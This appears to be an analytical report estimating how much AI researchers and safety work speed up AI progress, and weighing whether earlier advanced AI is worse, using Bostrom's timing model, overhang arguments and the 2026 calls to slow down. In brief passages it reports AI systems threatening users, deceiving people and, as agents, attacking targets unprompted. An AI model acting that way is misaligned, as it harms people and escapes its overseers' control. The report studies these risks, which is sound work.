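Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a trained network does what it does, can help advance capabilities because other people can use what the researchers learn. This is true even though the research seems safe because studying a model doesn't change it. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Mrs", an induction head uses the earlier "Mrs" to make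 "Dursley" more likely to come next. The researchers argued that induction heads explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

Later that year, a group that included Tri Dao, the lead developer of FlashAttention, was looking for an alternative to attention that needed less compute. They worked with state space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every word with every other. To find out why these models were worse at language, the group tested them on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads. The existing designs did badly, so the group built a new one, H3, that could store an earlier word and compare it with the current one. In 2023 an overlapping group used similar tasks to develop another design, Hyena. In small language models, Hyena matched a transformer's performance using 20% less training compute, a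 compute-equivalent gain of 1.25.

Neither design has replaced the transformer. Hyena's descendants have been most useful in models of DNA, such as Evo 2, where sequences are very long. Mamba, a state space model that Dao and Albert Gu released in late 2023, has had more influence on language models. They also tested it on an induction-head task. Companies including Nvidia and IBM have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention, and the leading American developers may have done something similar without disclosing it.

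Interpretability deserves only a little of the credit for this. It supplied a useful test, but Gu and others had developed the main ideas behind modern state space models before the work on induction heads, and researchers had used tasks that require recalling a paired item since at least 2016. H3's designers would probably have found the same weakness without Anthropic's paper, perhaps somewhat later. Still, the test of the balance would not have detected this spillover, because describing an induction head doesn't change a model's scores.

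### Evaluators and the founding of AI companies

In 2026, people in the AI safety community were debating a much larger possible side effect. Critics said the community had helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, that these companies were responsible for a large share of the past decade's progress, and that any estimate leaving them out is far too low. They argued that safety researchers sped up AI mostly by taking AGI seriously before others did, working out what it might look like, and then joining or founding companies to build it.

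The critics also thought that evaluators contribute more to AI progress than they realise. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a skilled person. Such results can show developers which abilities to work on and investors how quickly AI is improving, even though the testing itself doesn't improve a model. Expert 5's list of ways to burn the capabilities commons included showing off exciting abilities, and a chart meant as a warning can do that too. But developers run many tests of their own and investors can try the products, so METR's results probably add little for either. They may be more useful to governments and the public, who have fewer ways to check companies' claims. Nobody has measured these effects.

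Defenders of safety work replied that the situation has changed. When few people took AGI seriously, safety researchers made up a large share of those who did, so their ideas and choice of employer could matter a great deal. AI companies now discuss AGI routinely, so one more person worrying about it adds much less. Safety researchers are also a small share of the people advancing capabilities but a large share of those studying safety. A project's effect on safety should therefore matter more than its effect on capabilities, unless it has no plausible way of helping. One defender also doubted that extra time would be worth much if few people were using it to work on the dangers.

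The critics answered that many researchers now talk about AGI only because it has become respectable, and are less likely to think hard about what comes next. They pointed to Anthropic, which started far behind its rivals but caught up after taking ideas such as self-improving AI more seriously than they did. That fits the critics' argument, but Anthropic's experienced staff from OpenAI and ample funding may also explain its progress.

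The defenders seem right that a typical newcomer has less effect than before. This doesn't refute the claim about the past, which depends on how soon Google or someone else would have done what OpenAI did. Nor does it apply to the unusual newcomer who founds another frontier company. But founding such a company is a decision to build stronger models, so this report defines it as an intended advance, even if the founders' motive is safety.

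### Does safety work make AI easier to sell?

Safety research could also bring dangerous systems into use sooner without making any model more capable. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a child, so whoever fixes that fault also creates a market for the robot. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models and defences against them, warns in its X-Risk Sheet that automated tools for finding a model's weaknesses could make AI more reliable and so strengthen the economic case for giving it more autonomy. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that if engineers could reliably detect hidden behaviour that an attacker had planted in a model, armed forces might trust AI more and use it in weapons.

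Safety research can cause harm when a company will accept more risk than the people affected would. Suppose a company will release a system if it estimates the chance of catastrophe at below 5%, while the public would want it below 0.1%. The system's risk is 8%, so the company holds it back. Safety researchers then reduce the risk to 4%, and the company releases it. Their work has halved the system's risk but raised the risk to the public from zero to 4%. If the company would have released the system at 8% anyway, the same work would have halved the risk to the public.

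The argument depends on companies holding back systems they consider too dangerous. Microsoft kept its Bing chatbot running after the chatbot threatened users, which suggests at least some companies don't wait for safety researchers to fix a fault. The stakes were low in that case, though, and a company might be more careful if it thought its own staff could die. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered a version of the objection in which safety work creates a false sense of security. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort in 2022, but the field should guard against the problem later.

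The value of safety research also depends on who would otherwise do it. A company that sells a chatbot has a strong reason to stop it from insulting customers, so an outside researcher who helps with this may mostly save the company money, which it can spend on capabilities. Theoretical work on much more powerful systems benefits every developer, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. An outsider who does this work is more likely to add something that wouldn't otherwise exist. That makes the work more valuable if it succeeds, but more harmful if it only makes a dangerous system look safe enough to sell.

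Some safety methods have the opposite problem, because they cost money and customers don't notice the benefit. In 2026 some supporters of regulation argued that only cautious companies adopt such methods voluntarily, which slows those companies down and helps reckless competitors take the lead. Voluntary adoption can be weak, as when Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about adversarial training in 2022 and most companies that used image classifiers did without it because of the cost and the loss of accuracy.

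## How much does one more researcher speed up AI?

A rough calculation suggests that a year's work by an average AI researcher brings later advances forward by about five minutes. The true figure could easily be several times larger or smaller. The few people who invent something like the transformer or release something like ChatGPT have a far greater effect than the average.

### Why progress grows more slowly than headcount

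Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates what goes into the work to what comes out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from one that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. L is the number of researchers, and Ȧ is the rate at which A improves.

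The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is probably well below 1 in AI, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share a limited supply of chips. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder ideas get to find as the field advances. If β is positive, each further 1% gain in efficiency takes more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Bloom and others that found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required an ever larger research effort.

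An exponent like λ is also called an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. In an early-2023 forum discussion under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a commenter guessed that 10% more people doing capabilities work would speed up progress by only about 3%, because of crowding and the importance of compute. The commenter was apparently Paul Christiano, since a reply mentioned the commenter's early work on human feedback. The guess implies an elasticity of about 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace by about 23%. The commenter called the argument rough and had no measurements to support it.

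Another way to estimate the elasticity is to look at company budgets. If a company spends its money well, its last dollar on salaries should buy as much progress as its last dollar on chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that labour's share of research spending then equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If doubling every input doubles the rate of improvement, 10% more researchers would make algorithms improve about 3% faster.

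This estimate leaves out the growth in training compute, so it agrees with the forum guess less well than it seems to. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year while training compute grows four- to fivefold, algorithms account for a little over 40% of the combined growth on a log scale. The elasticity for AI progress as a whole would then be about 0.14, roughly half the commenter's figure.

### The five-minute estimate

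Nobody has an agreed count of the people who advance AI capabilities, so 30,000 is an assumption. One more researcher raises that number by 1/30,000. With an elasticity of 0.3, the pace of progress rises by

0.3 × 1/30,000 = 1/100,000

After a year, the field is a hundred-thousandth of a year ahead of where it would have been, or 5.3 minutes.

Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours collection makes a similar calculation with a smaller field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more author was an increase of 1/6,000. That is a share of the people, and it would equal the speedup only if the elasticity were 1. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

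| Researchers | Elasticity | Time gained from one year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.14 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 5.3 minutes |
| 30,000 | 1 | 17.5 minutes |
| 6,000 | 0.3 | 26 minutes |
| 6,000 | 1 | 1.5 hours |
| 100 | 0.3 | 26 hours |

The last row comes closer to describing the few people who worked on large language models before GPT-3. Each of a hundred equally important researchers would have had about the effect Christiano guessed for his own early work, a few tenths of a percent. But if he also supplied the elasticity, the match only shows that his guesses are consistent with each other.

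An individual's effect shrinks as the field grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. If the whole field doubled every year, someone who joined now and stayed for ten years would speed up AI by less than 11 minutes in total, with half of that coming from the first year.

The head start can also shrink. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort, counting people and compute together, has been tripling each year. If results rise in proportion to effort, the field will do in four months next year what takes it a year now. A head start of 5.3 minutes then falls to 1.8 minutes after one year and 35 seconds after two. This assumes that the extra money and staff would have arrived on the same dates without the head start. If AI progress attracts them, the head start brings them slightly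 sooner, and more of it remains.

The forum commenter expected safety researchers to have an even smaller effect, because they aren't trying to speed up AI. If they made up 10% of all researchers and none of them worried about side effects, the commenter thought they would speed up progress by less than 1%. In a field of 30,000 researchers, each of the 3,000 safety researchers would then speed up progress by less than two minutes a year.

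The calculation works only for small changes in the number of researchers. If 1,000 of the 30,000 left, progress would slow by about 1%, or nearly four days a year. If half left, it would slow by 19%. If all of them left, the delay would be more than 30,000 times five minutes a year, because nobody would be left to do the work.

### Would the company have hired someone else?

The five-minute estimate assumes that each additional applicant for AI jobs adds one researcher to the field. In practice, some new applicants take jobs that other people would have filled.

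A simple model of the labour market shows how many. An extra applicant makes researchers slightly easier to find, which lowers their pay slightly. Employers respond by creating more jobs, and some other people respond by choosing a different career. Let d be the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1%, and s the percentage by which the number of other people willing to do the work falls. Then one extra applicant raises total employment by

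d / (d + s)

With d = 1 and s = 0.5, the result is two thirds. If 30 more people applied in a field of 30,000, pay would fall by about 0.07%, employers would create 20 more jobs, and 10 other people would go elsewhere. The average effect of an extra applicant is therefore 3.5 minutes instead of 5.3.

These values of d and s are only illustrations. If every company had a fixed number of positions, d would be zero and an extra applicant would add no jobs. She would speed up AI only by as much as she was better than the person she kept out. If companies couldn't find enough qualified people at any salary, nearly every good applicant would add one researcher to the field. Which case applies may depend on the job, since a company can often fill a junior post from a long list of applicants but may search for months for someone who can run a large training project.

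The same adjustment applies to someone who leaves. Her employer would probably replace her, and the replacement might otherwise have worked outside AI, so in this example the field loses about two thirds of a researcher.

### People who are far from average

Expert 9 in the 80,000 Hours collection thinks averages are misleading because AI talent is extremely concentrated, with the best researchers and engineers each responsible for a large share of total progress. The expert gives no figures.

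Someone 100 times as productive as the average researcher would bring AI forward by nearly six hours a year, after the adjustment for hiring. There can't be many such people, because 300 of them would account for all the work of a field of 30,000. The hiring adjustment also suits them less well than it suits ordinary researchers, who can more plausibly say that someone else would have done the work just as well. If one of these exceptional researchers takes a job that an average researcher would have filled, the field gains the work of 99 average researchers, so the effect is closer to nine hours.

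A skewed distribution also lowers the figure for everyone else. If the top 1% of researchers did half the work, each of them would speed up AI by about four and a half hours a year before the hiring adjustment, and each of the others by less than three minutes.

Rare insights have a similar effect. Expert 11 imagines a researcher whose "stroke of genius" brings AGI forward by six months, which equals the average contribution from 50,000 years of work. Five minutes could therefore be the right average even if almost every researcher had no effect, as long as someone in a field of 30,000 had a six-month insight about every 20 months. A person choosing a job usually can't tell whether she will have such an insight, so five minutes would be a fair measure of her expected effect, though her actual effect would almost certainly be zero.

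The kind of work matters as well as the person. Expert 6 doesn't count most academic machine learning as work on AGI bottlenecks, and tells students not to worry because the vast majority of their projects won't matter much. An engineer who removes an obstacle for hundreds of colleagues can have a much larger effect. If she ends a delay that would have lasted another week without her, at a company responsible for a tenth of the field's progress, she may save the field about 17 hours, nearly 200 times what an average researcher saves it in a year.

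Some people speed up AI most through their effect on others. Expert 1 says that raising money for an AI company and publicizing its results to create excitement are jobs with unusual influence on capabilities. The people who decided to release ChatGPT also didn't need to do any research to speed up AI. Christiano's lowest estimate for the effect of the release was one week, which equals about 1,900 years of work by an average researcher.

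These exceptions are consistent with Expert 10's view that one engineer or researcher *usually* makes little difference. But they mean five minutes is a poor estimate for anyone who already has evidence of being unusual, such as a record of important results or control over a large budget.

### Joining the field or changing jobs within it

A researcher who moves between two similar AI companies doesn't change the number of people in the field. Her new employer gets ahead a little, and her old one falls behind a little until it replaces her. If she becomes 20% more productive because the new company has more chips, she speeds up AI by about one extra minute a year. That estimate may be too high, because her new colleagues might have used those chips if she hadn't joined.

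By moving, she might also take ideas from one company to the other, or help a careless company overtake a cautious one. The arithmetic doesn't cover these effects, but they are probably larger than a minute's difference in the overall pace.

For someone outside AI, the comparison is between AI research and her other career options. A physicist who becomes an AI researcher adds one person to the field, whereas a graduate choosing between AI companies has already decided to join it.

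Expert 9 says a talented person who moves from capabilities to safety has "double" the impact, by slowing down capabilities while speeding up safety. The same formula suggests that these two effects differ in size. With 3,000 safety researchers and an elasticity of 0.3, one more researcher advances safety research by about 53 minutes a year, while her absence from capabilities work delays AI by about five. If a minute of safety progress is worth as much as a minute of delay, leaving capabilities adds about a tenth to the benefit of joining safety. To double the benefit, a minute of delay would have to be worth about ten times as much as a minute of safety progress.

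### What changes when AI systems do research?

AI companies report that their own models now do much of the work. Anthropic has put the share of its code written by Claude, its AI model, at 80% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) and at over 90% (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less.

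More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI tools write 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because the tools make it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

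Cunningham and colleagues wanted to know whether AI's help with research could keep progress accelerating without any more people or chips. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms, but the effect has to be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and multiplied three numbers:

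- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- **The response of capabilities to algorithms.** When algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, the index rises by about 6.5 points.
- **The response of research to capabilities.** This is how much each extra point raises research productivity, and they had almost no direct evidence for it.

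For progress to keep accelerating by itself, the product must be greater than 1, so each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Even if AI had made researchers four times as productive between those two releases, that would be only about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

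On these figures, the loop wasn't strong enough to sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out that the loop soon will be. Their calculation also leaves out the money that better AI brings in, which pays for more chips.

A stronger loop would help one researcher's five-minute head start last, because more of next year's research effort would come from AI that also arrived five minutes early. The head start still wouldn't grow into weeks, for the same reason that RLHF's one-off gain didn't grow over time.

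### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The effect of automation depends partly on whether labour can substitute for compute. If it can, a company with many AI researchers could choose its experiments more carefully and get the same results from fewer chips. Otherwise, the AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this bottleneck one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware.

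OpenAI's spending shows how much research depends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model, rather than on final training runs. A 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how easily companies could replace one with the other, but the results were inconclusive.

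People who doubt that compute is such a tight limit sometimes imagine a company with as many chips as OpenAI but whose staff think ten times more slowly. With a constant elasticity of 0.3, that company would make progress half as fast as OpenAI. Many people would expect it to be much slower, perhaps ten times slower. If so, the doubters argue, staff who thought ten times faster than today's should speed up progress about tenfold, unless today's researchers happen to think at exactly the speed beyond which faster thinking stops helping.

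This is a good reason to doubt that 0.3 applies to large changes, but it doesn't prove that the speedup would match the slowdown. Companies deliberately choose their mix of researchers and chips, so one that suddenly lost 90% of its thinking time would leave chips idle, and one whose thinking time grew tenfold might run short of them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or at least asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

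### Does a human researcher matter less or more?

If AI systems can do everything a human researcher does, adding one more human speeds up progress less. If AI did the work of 270,000 people alongside the 30,000 humans, one more human would add 1/300,000 to the total labour instead of 1/30,000. With the same elasticity, her effect would fall from 5.3 minutes to 32 seconds. It would fall further if compute became the main limit, because more labour, human or AI, would then achieve little.

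Humans matter more if AI does part of the work and they have to do the rest. The Next Web reports that as Claude writes more code at Anthropic, the time people need to review it has become the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If writing code takes half of a project's time and reviewing it takes the other half, even instant coding can only double the speed.

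After that doubling, each reviewer contributes to twice as many projects, but the whole field also moves twice as fast, so her work still brings AGI forward by the same amount of calendar time. Her effect in minutes rises only if the field's pace becomes more sensitive to the number of humans. If human work were the only limit and progress rose in proportion to it, the elasticity would be 1, and an average researcher among 30,000 would bring AGI forward by 17.5 minutes for each year of work.

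The effect could be much larger if only a few people did the work that AI couldn't. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, The Decoder reports, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If ten such companies did all the important research, one more person would be a thousandth of the human workforce and would bring AI forward by 2.6 hours a year with an elasticity of 0.3, or nearly nine hours with an elasticity of 1. The companies would presumably choose such people carefully, so these figures are a poor guide to a typical applicant's effect.

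Salaries may indicate whether human researchers are becoming easier to replace. If they are, and companies spend their money well, the share of research budgets spent on their pay should fall. A fall from a third to a tenth would cut the lower estimate of 2.5 minutes to about 45 seconds. If human judgement becomes the bottleneck, companies should bid up the pay of people who have it, and labour's share should fall less or even rise. OpenAI's rapid increase in compute for coding models is consistent with a falling share, but the company may also have increased spending on staff. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for research, and asked the companies to publish it.

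## Is it worse if advanced AI arrives sooner?

Each year, an average researcher may bring forward the arrival of advanced AI by only about five minutes, but it would then reach everyone five minutes sooner. Whether that harms people depends on how much safer they would be with more time to prepare, and on how many would die before the benefits arrived.

### What five minutes is worth

Suppose delaying advanced AI by a year would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average. Five minutes is about a hundred-thousandth of a year, so a five-minute delay would save about 800. But about 60 million people die every year. If getting advanced AI a year earlier would prevent a share f of one year's deaths, a five-minute delay would lead to about 600f more deaths.

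| Fall in extinction risk from a year's delay | Expected lives saved by five minutes' delay | Value of f that cancels this out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 8 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 80 | 13% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 400 | 67% |
| 1 percentage point | 800 | More than 100% |

In the last row, delay is better even if advanced AI would have prevented every death that year. In the first row, delay is worse if AI would have prevented more than about one death in 75. Speeding up AI by an hour instead of five minutes multiplies both the benefit and the harm by 12, so the size of the speedup doesn't determine whether it is good or bad.

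If the research starts a year earlier, the clinical trials also finish a year earlier, however long they take. The extra deaths prevented still add up to a share f of one year's deaths, so slow trials alone don't make f small. The share is small if AI prevents few deaths even in the long run, or if other research would have found the same treatments by then.

Counting lives also leaves out how many years each person would gain or lose. If AI cures diseases without slowing ageing, most of the people it saves will be old and may gain ten years each, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. If AI reverses ageing, this difference mostly disappears.

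### The case for more time

One reason to want a delay is Expert 3's argument that some safety problems take years however many people work on them. Another is that laws and treaties take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts slow political institutions with AI models, which he writes went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours collection adds that if AGI comes sooner, people who care about safety have less time to reach senior positions in the organisations building it.

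How much a year's delay would help depends on how much work remains. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably need an agreement. On this view, much of the value of a short delay comes from giving them more time to negotiate one.

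In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputed the view, then common in AI safety, that slowing AI down was hopeless. She pointed out that societies have held back other technologies, including human cloning and nuclear power. She also thought people were too quick to call AI an arms race, since winning is worth little if the winner's own system is likely to kill everyone. Human cloning is a weak precedent because customers never spent billions on it, as they did on nuclear power. Governments can already delay AI products. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, though this may not have delayed research on the next ones.

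The best reply is that people may waste the extra time. Most of the prominent calls to slow down in 2026 came after AI agents had attacked real companies or after a sudden jump in capabilities. If governments act only when they see trouble, they might not have prepared much during an extra year with weaker systems.

### How many people would die waiting?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case against long delays. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In this paper, he considers only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

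In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the average would rise to about 1,400 years, because only about 0.07% of healthy young adults die each year. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

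That model compares launching now with never launching, but a researcher only changes the date slightly. Bostrom's next model is more relevant because it asks how long to wait. The risk starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a steady rate r. People die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The wait that gives people the most years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

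If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the starting risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, it is about nine years, and with 5%, there should be no wait.

The eight-month answer depends heavily on the death rate. Waiting a year cuts the risk by two percentage points, but in the model 2.5% of people die in the meantime, so the gain and the loss are close. In reality, only about 0.8% of people die each year, less than a third as many. Bostrom gets 2.5% from the average person's 40 remaining years of life (1/40), as though a child were as likely to die this year as an 80-year-old.

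With the true death rate, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. Bostrom's more elaborate models start from the same 2.5%, so they probably understate the best wait too, though not necessarily by as much.

Those models add other things people care about. If people value the near future more than the distant future, or don't want to gamble the years they already have, a longer wait is usually better. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life today, it is worth launching sooner. The best wait is longest when safety work moves at a moderate speed, because very fast work needs only a short wait and very slow work achieves little even in a long one.

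Bostrom also notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young people who are healthy and comfortable. The surgery comparison leaves out this conflict, since a patient decides only for herself.

Counting future generations changes the answer much more. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that Bostrom had planned to analyse which timing would minimise extinction risk, but left that for later work. He appears to have replied in the comments that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. In 2003, he had shown that if future people count too, even a very long delay can in theory be worthwhile to reduce the risk of extinction.

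Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival might not want to delay advanced AI forever, because other dangers continue in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the two kinds of risk. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk from other dangers during that year. If pandemics, wars and other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove that risk, a year's delay has to cut the AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so better safety methods might encourage them to launch sooner.

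### Does safety research need stronger models first?

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom, whose slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", wants developers to hurry only until they reach AGI, and then to be ready to pause before they deploy it widely.

Safety researchers can learn more once they have the real system, because they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes that safety progress is very fast for the first weeks or months after AGI becomes possible, fast for about another year, and slower after that. Under some assumptions, it is best to speed up the stage before AGI and spend part of the time saved on a pause before launch. In one example, AGI would normally be five years away, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

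A researcher who speeds up AI today helps only with the first half of this plan, because she can't make anyone take the pause. Bostrom himself says the leading company is at most a few months ahead, so it couldn't pause alone for long before a competitor caught up. If developers hurry through both stages, the early arrival leaves less time.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) agrees that the stage matters, but argues for slowing down now. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can act as agents and deceive people, so researchers can learn a great deal from them.

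If he's right, the same five minutes may do more harm now than ten years ago. A discovery in 2017 brought the whole schedule forward without shortening the period in which models are worth studying, whereas a discovery made during that period shortens it. That would support Expert 8's doubt that early speed-ups reduced safety much, though they still left less time for governments and for theoretical work that doesn't need strong models.

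### Would an earlier AGI face fewer competitors?

Expert 4 suggested that if AGI came sooner, fewer organisations would be building it at the critical time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a reason to want fewer. In the paper's model, companies divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. When more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

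They also find a critical market size above which companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", using methods that economists developed for deciding when to invest. Dropping out would not protect a company, because a catastrophe caused by a competitor would destroy it too.

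In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

But the models don't show that faster progress leads to fewer competitors. ChatGPT sped up AI partly by drawing new companies into the field. Faster progress leaves newcomers less time to catch up, but the excitement around it can bring them in earlier. For ordinary technical work, such as making a GPU program a little faster, both effects are probably tiny.

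People disagree in a similar way about whether countries should race. Those who want the United States to race often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever China does. *Against racing to AGI* disputes this, arguing that racing makes the other side more likely to race too.

### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential, in chips, money or known methods, that developers could quickly turn into capabilities. The worry is that a slowdown lets this potential build up, making progress more abrupt when it resumes.

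Suppose developers stopped training stronger models for two years, while each year training methods still became three times as efficient and the compute available for a training run still grew four- to fivefold. They could then train a model with the equivalent of 144 to 225 times as much compute as the last one. Society would have had no chance to adjust to models of intermediate strength. Bostrom also mentions a more extreme case, in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous systems on hardware that anyone can buy.

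Expert 6 makes a milder version of the argument about money. If companies spend more on large models now, they have less room to increase spending suddenly when AGI is close, and the world has more time with systems that are nearly as capable. That would draw attention to alignment and make it easier to study.

The two-year example is too pessimistic because much of the potential wouldn't build up. AI companies buy most of Nvidia's chips, and they pay for the chips partly by selling better models or promising investors that better models are coming. If the companies couldn't train better models, they would probably buy fewer chips and hire fewer researchers.

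A pause can also be worthwhile even if progress jumps afterwards. Suppose AGI is six years away, and developers pause for two years, then make up one year of progress almost immediately. AGI arrives in seven years instead of six, so lawmakers and safety researchers gain a year, but they never get to study the models that would have come out during the skipped year of progress. If developers made up both years, the pause would gain no time and progress would be more abrupt.

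In the most direct reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture argues that removing an overhang itself advances capabilities, since somebody has to find out what existing systems can do. It gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which made models much more capable once companies learned of the technique and trained models to use it. Conjecture also warns that nobody can say which abilities are safe in which model. A technique that is harmless in GPT-3 may be harmful in a later model whose developers build it in from the start.

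Conjecture is right that using up an overhang brings capabilities forward. People who worry about overhangs can accept this and still think steadier progress later is worth the lost time. But they would need to show that the benefit of steadier progress is large enough, and nobody has measured that benefit.

The overhang argument also supports larger training runs much better than it supports more efficient training methods. A larger run uses up potential that could have caused a jump later, while a more efficient method adds potential by letting everyone do more with the chips they already own. FlashAttention also adds potential in this way, so the people who write such software can't easily defend it as a way of reducing an overhang.

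If overhangs are a serious danger, delay could raise the risk of extinction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a year's delay would cut that risk by 0.5 percentage points, and a 40% chance that it would raise it by 0.3. On average the delay cuts the risk by 0.18 points, so a five-minute delay saves 144 lives. If advanced AI would prevent 20% of deaths, the same five-minute delay also leads to 120 deaths that AI would have prevented, so delay is slightly better. At 30%, it leads to 180 such deaths, and delay is worse.

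### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't ask for a stop or a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories turned to a government because industry leaders increasingly thought progress might have to slow, but no company could risk slowing down alone.

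Senior people at AI companies soon went further. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". A few days later, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to work on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support.

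Amodei didn't put a number on "greatly". If the risk of extinction were 10% and two extra years halved it, each year would cut the risk by 2.5 percentage points, and every five minutes would save an expected 2,000 lives. That is more than three times as many as earlier medical benefits could save in the simple count of lives. But some of the dangers he describes, such as AI agents taking over much of the internet, would do great damage without killing everyone, so he may have had a much smaller extinction risk in mind.

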